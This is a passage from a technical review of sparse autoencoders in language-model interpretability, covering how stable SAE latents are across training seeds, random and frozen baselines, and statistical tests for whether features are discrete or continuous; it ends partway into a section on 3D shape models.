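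The proportions depended on the type of SAE. The table gives results for the same layer and number of latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. HierarchicalTopK is trained to work at several values of $K$ at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
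|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

L1 SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK SAEs only up to a point, and about 8% remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

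Unstable latents also had less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fair. This still did much less damage than removing the stable ones.

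Unstable and stable latents tended to respond to different things. In automatically written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32%, respectively. For example, one unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and one stable latent responded to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

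### Unstable latents, stable subspaces

A latent that never reappears in SAEs trained from other seeds may represent nothing in particular, or it may be one of many ways to describe a region of activation space that every SAE covers. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for many unstable latents. They found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents explained almost as much of the variance among a second SAE's unstable latents as the second SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on another SAE.

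However, the shared region is large. The unstable latents' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, was 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of arbitrary directions, so only overlap above that level is evidence of shared structure.

To test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated to each other, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents matched to the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the region containing them.

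The 20 directions in the plane were separate by construction, and each was either present at full strength or absent. Crowded discrete features are therefore enough to cause the pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that crowding explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

### Are stable latents discrete features?

A latent that recurs in almost every run may not be a separate unit of the model, because latents spaced evenly around a circle can also give $\hat{p}$ = 1. At a threshold of 0.7, four latents per SAE are enough, even if each SAE places the first at a random angle. With three latents, the probability of a match would be about 0.76, and with two, about 0.51.

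A stricter threshold helps distinguish the two cases. At a cosine of 0.95, the probability for the four latents drops to 0.40, whereas latents that accurately capture separate features would still match. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell for every type of SAE. But it would also fall if SAEs recovered discrete features imprecisely, so the decline alone doesn't show which case is true.

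The activity of matched latents is more informative. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and found that 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. These stable latents were active on the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. If SAEs cut a continuum at random places, a latent would usually overlap with two neighbours in the other SAE. If it shifted by a quarter of its width, it would share 75% of its range with one neighbour and 25% with the other. Most stable latents evidently form in nearly the same place in each run.

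That is evidence against arbitrary cuts, but latents could return to the same place on a continuum for other reasons. Text mentions noon more often than 11:40, and a latent could form at a common value in every run even if the model represents all the times in between. Data order could also lead different seeds to divide the continuum in the same way, since Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave their SAEs the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their SAEs easier to match.

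They also found that a latent's stability can be predicted from a single SAE. The best predictor was neighbour crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity with the ten nearest decoder directions in its own dictionary. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time but more frequently active only 61% of the time.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that every SAE would find isolated directions and that crowded regions would leave more freedom. The artificial example of Gerasimov and colleagues suggests the same. A latent in a crowded region might simply have more chances to match a neighbour of its true counterpart, but the activity of matched latents agreed best in the most crowded regions, which is evidence against this explanation. Crowding in a plane can make latents unstable, but it doesn't seem to be the usual cause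 of instability in real models.

The peak near 1 is good evidence that SAEs recover something reproducible from one model, and a matching test between models should give more weight to the latents in that peak. A researcher would have to examine the activations between these latents to show that they are discrete.

### Direction, activity and effect

Nearly all these results compare decoder directions, but two latents with the same direction can still behave differently. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions $d_j$ and $d_k$, and activation similarity is the co-activation $\rho_{jk}$. Causal similarity compares how removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output.

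Decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. For example, an SAE might have one latent for "bank" in the river sense and another for the money sense, with both using the same decoder direction. Their decoder similarity would be 1 and their co-activation would be 0.

Causal similarity depends on both. If the rest of the model acts on the activations as a fixed matrix $J$, then

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{jk}\,\cos\left(J d_j,\ J d_k\right)$$

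Suppose the two directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and later layers depend only on the first coordinate. The directions are perpendicular, but both have the same effect on the output, so the causal similarity equals $\rho_{jk}$, the highest value it can take in this simplified case. Real models aren't linear, so the formula is only an approximation for them.

Li tested the effects directly, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP instead of language models. Li removed a latent's contribution in one SAE, separately removed its match's contribution in another, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three setups, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed among SAEs trained on Gaussian noise, and none passed when Li shuffled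 the matches between real SAEs.

A cosine above 0.7 wasn't enough. In the setup with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed although both their encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7. The reason is already visible at the layer where the SAE operates. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the co-activation and $r$ the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. The relative squared difference between the two contributions is then

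$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

At $c$ = 0.7, this is 0.6 even if the latents have identical activity, and no choice of $r$ can bring it below 0.51. If the strengths are equal, $c$ and $\rho$ must both be about 0.94 for it to reach 0.25. Li found that this calculation predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setup. Meeting the usual threshold of 0.7 therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that they are interchangeable.

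### Matching whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching also fails when one latent in an SAE corresponds to several in another. Suvorikova and colleagues address this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Each latent receives a weight proportional to its average squared activity. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs $2(1 - \rho_{jk})$, which is 0 for identical activity and 2 for latents that are never active together. The transport plan $P_{jk}$ moves all the weight of the first dictionary onto the second, and its total cost measures how different the dictionaries are:

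$$D = \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, 2(1 - \rho_{jk})$$

If a latent is split equally among four others, the plan assigns a quarter of its weight to each, whereas one-to-one matching would keep only one of them. Two SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories, each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the weight the second received, because the second latent was broader. A single similarity score would not show this difference.

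The method can also measure how much different groups of latents contribute to the disagreement. In three other small language models, the most active latents held half the weight and produced 16–29% of the total disagreement, while the least active held a tenth of the weight and produced 28–40%. Rare latents contribute far more than their activity would suggest, which is consistent with the lower cosines that Song and colleagues found for them.

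The weights, costs and plan all come from the same sample of documents, so their errors are related. Suvorikova and colleagues derive confidence intervals that account for this. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5–95.5% of the time, but coverage fell well below 95% when a few rare documents had a large influence. The intervals don't include variation between seeds, which researchers can estimate only by training more SAEs.

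## Autoencoders with random parts and autoencoders on untrained models

Latents that reappear after retraining must reflect something in the model's activations, but that could be as simple as the tokens in the text. Researchers usually support stronger claims with scores, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations or how easily its latents can be described. Such a score is evidence that an SAE has found a model's features only if an SAE that cannot have found them scores lower. Researchers have built SAEs for this comparison by fixing part of the SAE at random values or by training it on the activations of an untrained transformer.

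### Recovering a known list of features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last type nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one) recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version of the test.

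Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Explained variance gives most weight to common, strong features, and a large dictionary can rebuild activations from directions that match none of them. Here again, SAEs failed to find a clean list of features even though one existed, so such failures are weak evidence for the continuity null.

The features in this test occurred independently, which is unrealistic, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK. It was 0.38–0.50 for the other three types of autoencoder, including BatchTopK, although they explained 84–89% of the variance. TopK and BatchTopK are nearly the same method, so feature recovery seems to depend heavily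 on details of training.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, so training can only change when and how strongly each latent is active. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training changes what the latent adds to the reconstruction. In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

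They trained these versions on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, then gave them three tests besides reconstruction:

- For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a latent from up to 15 texts that activated it strongly. A second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.
- For probing, a simple classifier had to detect a concept, such as the language or sentiment of a text, from a single latent. Guessing would again score 0.5.
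- For causal editing, the researchers replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model would then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline does well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma show:

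| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability and probing tests both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Only freezing the encoder removes what these tests are supposed to measure, and the autoencoder with a frozen encoder did noticeably worse. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas latents in the autoencoder with a soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder was free to learn, averaged 0.88.

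The editing scores also need to be compared with the score of an SAE that does nothing. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, probably because an SAE that changes nothing fails to edit the target fact but preserves all the others. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, so the baselines could not do much worse. On layer 12, trained SAEs scored further above this level, and only the soft-frozen decoder did about as well.

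Across all the settings, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The other comparisons may lack statistical power, since each version had only three seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one unchanged SAE on layer 12 of Gemma five times and estimated that two single-latent probing scores must differ by 0.035 to be reliably distinguishable. The gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is slightly smaller than that, although averaging over seeds makes smaller gaps detectable.

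### Does a soft-frozen decoder still learn?

The soft-frozen decoder was the only baseline that performed comparably at editing, so it matters whether its directions are effectively random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they are, because the constraint keeps each latent in a small region around its starting direction, and the latent can match a feature exactly only if the feature's direction lies in that region. With 73,728 latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, they put the probability of this for an arbitrary feature below $10^{-315}$.

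The calculation doesn't settle the matter, because a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. Let $w$ be the latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it, as almost any feature roughly would be in so many dimensions. The constraint allows the decoder direction

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The best of 73,728 completely random directions would reach only about 0.1, so a soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about any feature.

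Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint and found that the probing and editing scores remained largely stable. A comparison with their fully frozen decoder, using the same kind of random start, shows how much even a little movement helps. The second column gives the highest cosine that a latent could reach with a feature perpendicular to its start:

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
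|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No constraint | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A minimum cosine of 0.95 lets each decoder direction turn by at most 18 degrees. Allowing this rotation closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and trained decoders, and 75% of the gap in editing. The objection that a soft-frozen decoder still learns is therefore right about editing, where matching trained SAEs depends on what the decoder has learned. This learning doesn't explain the probing results, since the fully frozen decoder did at least as well as the soft-frozen ones.

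Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline after noticing that one ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They suggest that much of SAEs' performance comes from such small adjustments, which they call lazy training. But directions can keep improving after reconstruction levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.4 times the level of random dictionaries.

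Many latents in ordinary SAEs reappear across seeds, which is further evidence that these SAEs learn more than the soft-frozen constraint would allow. Suppose two SAEs start from unrelated directions and each learns a feature only as far as that constraint allows, so that each latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. The cosine between the two latents would then be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 that many latents in ordinary SAEs exceed across seeds.

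### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

All the frozen baselines receive activations from a trained model. If that model gives related texts similar activations, even a latent with a random encoder direction can pick out a meaningful group. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights.

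They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to the same models before training. They also made two randomized copies of each trained model. In the first, they replaced every weight with random noise, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the original token embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

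A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The random transformers often scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control was near chance. On reconstruction measures, including explained variance, the random transformers were also mostly closer to the trained ones than to the control. The interpretability scores of trained and random transformers differed somewhat for the smallest models, but the gap was narrower for larger ones.

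What did separate them was how many different tokens activated a latent. If $p_j(t)$ is the share of latent $j$'s activity that falls on token $t$, in the texts that activate it most, the entropy of its activity is

$$H_j = -\sum_t p_j(t)\log_2 p_j(t)$$

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had high entropy but poor descriptions, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many tokens and still easy to describe.

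Single-token latents probably explain much of the tie, since "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and check. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* made this point about an earlier version of the paper. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents, along with others active on seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts.

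Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an untrained network would have such latents. Text may already have a sparse structure that a random network preserves, since multiplying by a weight matrix changes the features' directions but not their strengths. Alternatively, random networks may create or sharpen sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed sparse artificial data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could describe the sparse data with far less activity than the noise before this step, but the difference was small afterwards. The researchers found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in transformers.

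Other measures distinguish trained from untrained models more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high interpretability scores, but did not reappear across seeds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without training an SAE. Of 175 candidates, it found none in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B.

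### What interpretability scores can support

A high interpretability score shows that a description predicts when a latent is active. Latents from untrained models can also score highly, so a high score can't establish that a trained model has learned a feature. It also can't distinguish a discrete feature from part of a continuum. A latent covering 8:00 to 16:00 on a circle of hours is easy to describe as "times during the working day", and it could score as well as a latent for a separate concept. Interpretability scores are therefore not evidence against the continuity null. They aren't evidence against the correspondence null either, because they rate latents in one model at a time.

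A tie with a random baseline doesn't show that features are absent, because the score may be too crude to detect them. Chanin tested several scores on artificial data with known features. When a classifier could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, it was over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE. Yet the average cosine between the latents and their matching true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another score, which measures how much removing latents corrects a biased classifier, 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat a perfect dictionary of the true features.

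In the latest abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues write that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the conference abstract, they conclude only that current scores are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and the frozen baselines support no more than that. Heap and colleagues are similarly careful not to claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones.

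Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them separately on each score. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a frozen decoder as a baseline for SAEs trained on Earth-observation data. An SAE that clearly beats these baselines has probably learned something about the model, but its latents could still be dividing up a continuum.

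## Statistics that separate clusters from a continuum

An SAE can turn a continuum into a list of latents, so testing whether features are discrete requires looking for gaps in the activations themselves. Most statistical tests for gaps were designed for data with few dimensions, and in activation space they can find gaps that don't exist or miss ones that do. They also test only whether ordinary text produces intermediate activations, which is one part of the continuity null. Testing whether those activations carry intermediate meanings requires sensitivity tests, such as the one that *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) applies to weekdays.

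### The dip test

The simplest sign of two clusters is a distribution with two peaks. Hartigan's dip test measures how far a set of numbers is from having only one. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) gives the definition

$$\mathrm{Dip}(F) = \inf_{G \in \mathcal{U}}\ \sup_x\ |F(x) - G(x)|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of the data at or below $x$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all single-peaked distributions. The formula finds the single-peaked distribution that stays closest to the data and returns the largest remaining difference. The null hypothesis is that the data have one peak. To get a p-value, researchers usually compare the dip with those of samples from a uniform distribution, which *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes as the least favourable case. This makes the test cautious, so it raises few false alarms but misses shallow dips.

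A feature can also have two real states without its readings forming two peaks. Suppose the two states are equally common, and readings along some direction are normally distributed around $-a$ in one state and $a$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the combined density at the midpoint is $\varphi(a)$ and its second derivative is $(a^2 - 1)\,\varphi(a)$. The midpoint is a peak if $a$ is below 1 and a trough if $a$ is above 1, so two peaks appear only when the states' means are more than two standard deviations apart.

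| Distance between states | Density at each state's mean | Density at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| 2.5 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.130 |

When the two states are 1.5 apart, the most common reading is halfway between them. The dip test can't distinguish these data from a continuum, even with a larger sample.

### Choosing a direction to test

The dip test takes one number per activation, but each activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers. A researcher could test every axis separately, but would then have to divide the significance level by at least 2,304. Superposition also makes it unlikely that clusters line up with an axis.

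*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) avoids choosing a direction by testing the distances between all pairs of points, since pairs within a cluster should be closer than pairs in different clusters. This works poorly in thousands of dimensions. If two clusters in Gemma's activation space have centers 10 units apart, with noise of standard deviation 1 along every axis, the average distance is about 67.9 within a cluster and 68.6 between clusters, each with a standard deviation of about 1. The distances therefore form a single peak, even though the clusters hardly overlap.

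Searching for the direction that best separates the data can make a continuum look clustered. With 1,000 activations in 2,304 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups, including random ones. *Rank-transformed subsampling* describes how to avoid this by choosing the direction on half of the data and running the dip test on the other half.

Testing for a difference between clusters after finding them is also misleading. If an algorithm splits a normal distribution down the middle, the means of the two halves differ by 2.6 times the standard deviation of each half, and a test of the difference will be highly significant. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) proposes applying the dip test to the two clusters together, which would correctly find one peak here.

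### The gap statistic

The gap statistic estimates the number of clusters. It compares how well $k$ clusters fit the data with how well they fit data that have none:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

$W_k$ is the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres, and $E^*$ is the average over datasets drawn uniformly from a box around the real data. The researcher chooses the smallest $k$ after which the gap stops rising significantly. Under the null hypothesis, the chosen value is $k = 1$.

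The uniform box is a bad model of activations. Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle and the box is a square. Clustering divides the circle into $k$ arcs, so $W_k$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/k^2$. In the square, it falls only in proportion to $1/k$. Each doubling of $k$ therefore raises the gap by about $\log 2$, or 0.69, without limit, and a circle of hours would appear to have as many clusters as the largest $k$ tested. This happens whenever a continuum has fewer dimensions than the box around it.

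Other ways of counting clusters disagree with one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors from 15 language models on each of 12 topics and converted them into embeddings. Mixture models found 22–41 clusters per topic, a density-based algorithm found 6–17, and a graph-based method found 4–23. All three methods found more than two clusters for every topic, which was all Schaeffer and colleagues needed to show, but the methods disagreed too much to establish the actual number.

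### Mixtures against continuous models

A mixture model assumes that each activation comes from one of several separate distributions. A continuous latent-variable model assumes instead that it depends on hidden coordinates that vary smoothly. To compare them, a researcher fits both to part of the data and scores them on the remaining $n$ activations:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{mix}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{cont}}(x_i)\right]$$

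A positive $\Delta$ favours the mixture. This comparison can detect states as close as 1.5 standard deviations apart, because two overlapping normal distributions have a flatter top than a single one. But the result depends heavily on the choice of continuous model.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models, can select two clusters in data that have no gap. For example, when the density falls smoothly as $e^{-x}$ from a single peak at 0, the best single normal distribution has an average log density of −1.42. A mixture of two normals, one fitted to the values below 1.5 and the other to those above, averages at least −1.26. Over 1,000 points, the mixture gains at least 160 units of log-likelihood, and BIC subtracts only about 10 for its three extra parameters. Scoring on held-out data doesn't help, because the mixture predicts skewed data better than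 a single normal does.

The number of components in a fitted mixture is also no guide to the number of states. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B:

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\ \mu_k,\ W_k W_k^{T} + \Psi\right)$$

Component $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and centre $\mu_k$. The ten columns of $W_k$ describe the main ways activations vary around that centre, and $\Psi$ is noise. With more components, each became narrower, and neighbouring ones often covered parts of a broader concept, such as emotions. Shafran and colleagues describe the components as tiling such concepts and don't claim that each component is a separate state.

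With a single component, this model is a continuous latent-variable model, but a poor rival for a mixture, because it can represent only a symmetrical, flat cloud. A mixture would beat it on any strongly curved manifold. A fair continuous rival has to be able to bend and to be skewed. (The mixture and separability indices for two-dimensional features test something else, whether such a feature breaks down into simpler ones.)

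### Density between cluster centres

Instead of fitting a model, a researcher can check whether activations are rarer between two clusters than inside them. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, estimated the density at each of $N$ activations as

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i}$$

where $V_i$ is the volume of the ball around activation $i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Between two peaks $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the algorithm finds the saddle, which is the densest point on the border between their clusters. It then tests whether $\log\rho^{\alpha} - \log\rho^{\alpha\beta}$, the difference in log density between peak and saddle, is larger than sampling error would produce. If it isn't, the algorithm merges the clusters. Using the saddle is better than using the straight midpoint, since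 the midpoint between opposite hours on a circle lies in the empty centre even if the circle has no gaps.

Doimo and colleagues gave 9,181 exam questions from 57 subjects to Llama-3-8B. When each prompt included five solved examples, 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 each consisted mainly of questions from a single subject. Without examples, every layer had fewer than 40 clusters.

The gaps are probably real for these prompts, but the prompts came from 57 separate exams. If the solved examples came from the question's own subject, as is standard for this benchmark, prompts within a subject also shared much of their text. Questions that mix physics and chemistry in varying proportions might fill the gap between the two subjects.

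The density estimates are also sensitive to small errors in distance, because the volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. The estimated dimension reached about 16 in the middle layers, where a 5% error in distance changes the density estimate by a factor of $1.05^{16}$, or about 2.2.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the data, whatever the size of the surrounding space. It is 0 for a set of isolated points, 1 for a circle and 2 for a surface, so a low value might seem to favour discrete features. The usual estimators use the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the maximum-likelihood version:

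$$\hat{d} = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{i<k} \log(r_k / r_i)}$$

The logic is that doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line but quadruples it on a surface.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension can't tell clusters from a continuum. Real clusters contain variation, so each has its own dimension, and ten separate five-dimensional clouds look the same locally as one. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimators are also badly biased, underestimating the true dimension by more as it grows. Published estimates typically rise in the early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in almost any standard network. The same contradiction arises if the data lie on several disconnected manifolds. The argument is less clear-cut for a single token in a language model, because its activation also includes information from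 earlier tokens, so its true dimension could rise.

The estimates also depend on the sample of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran 10,000 passages ending in a noun through Qwen3-8B and varied the number of different nouns. With few nouns, a point's $k$ nearest neighbours were all occurrences of the same noun, so the estimate measured how one word varies with context. It began to measure the relations between words once there were $10{,}000/k$ nouns, or about 78 for $k$ = 128. In natural text, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when both groups had 25 words with 400 passages each.

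Osman and colleagues checked that activations cluster by word. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours came from samples ending in the same noun. In the last layers, the share fell to 20–40% for the most varied samples, still far above chance. Almost any test on mixed text will therefore find clusters, because the vocabulary is discrete. A test of the continuity null should use many occurrences of a single token, or first subtract each token's average activation.

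### How often the tests find two states

A simulation in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. The paper adapts a test from brain research to language models and checks it on artificial data. The data imitate readings along one direction in a model's activations for texts with 0 to 8 clues about a concept. In graded datasets, the reading rises smoothly with the number of clues. In two-state datasets, more clues make the reading more likely to switch from a low to a high state. Each dataset has 10,752 readings for 64 concepts.

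| Test | Two states found in 600 two-state datasets | Two states found in 12,000 graded datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 18 | 0 |
| Two-part mixture chosen by BIC | 412 | 5,577 |
| Purpose-built procedure | 599 | 0 |

The dip test missed 97% of the two-state datasets, and the mixture rule found two states in almost half of the graded ones. The purpose-built procedure compares two families of models. If $y$ is the reading and $c$ the number of clues, the basic graded and two-state models are

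$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(c),\ \sigma(c)^2)$$

$$y \sim (1 - A(c))\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_L, \sigma_L^2) + A(c)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_H(c), \sigma_H^2)$$

where $A(c)$ is the probability of the high state, and $L$ and $H$ label the low and high states. Each family has four versions. Some graded versions let concepts differ in how many clues they need or in how much their readings vary, and another allows skewed readings.

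The procedure splits the concepts into five groups and holds out one at a time. It selects and fits the best version from each family using the other four groups, then scores both on the held-out concepts. It averages the difference in log score per reading over all 64 concepts and resamples the concepts 2,000 times to get a 95% interval. It reports two states only if the whole interval is above zero.

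Unlike the dip test, which looked at 2, 3 and 4 clues separately, this procedure combines the evidence from every number of clues. It also has the advantage of fitting the right models, because every simulated dataset came from one of them, so its success rate on real activations would probably be lower. The extra graded versions are also important, because the same decision rule found two states in 989 graded datasets when van Rooyen used only one basic model from each side. The full procedure's intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings, although all of them lay well below zero. Still, the simulation shows that a dip test that finds nothing is very weak evidence for a continuum.

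### Discreteness imposed by the encoder

These tests must be run on the model's activations, because an SAE's encoder produces discrete-looking values from any data. Suppose the encoder's weighted sum for a latent follows a standard normal distribution. Adding a bias of −2 and applying ReLU sets 97.7% of the values to exactly zero. The latent then looks mostly off and occasionally on, even though the weighted sum has a single smooth peak.

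TopK adds a gap because it acts roughly like a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 2, the same normal data give 97.7% zeros, nothing between 0 and 2, and a small group above 2. With 100,000 tokens, a dip test would decisively reject a single peak. Leaving out the zeros doesn't help, because the encoder has already set to zero the values between "off" and "on", where a real gap would be.

A better test projects raw activations onto the latent's direction, using text the SAE was not trained on. If the feature is rare, this takes a lot of text, because the dip can't exceed about half the share of the rarer state. For a feature present on 0.2% of tokens, the dip is at most about 0.001, and detecting even a perfectly separated state would take roughly 200,000 tokens.

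### A claim about 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report discrete features in Dora-VAE, a model that compresses a 3D object into 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point on the object, and rebuilds the shape from them. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents, eight of them active on average. Most latents were active in stripes along one spatial axis, as if each marked a region. This surprised the researchers because the points are spread fairly evenly through space, and three continuous features could describe their positions.

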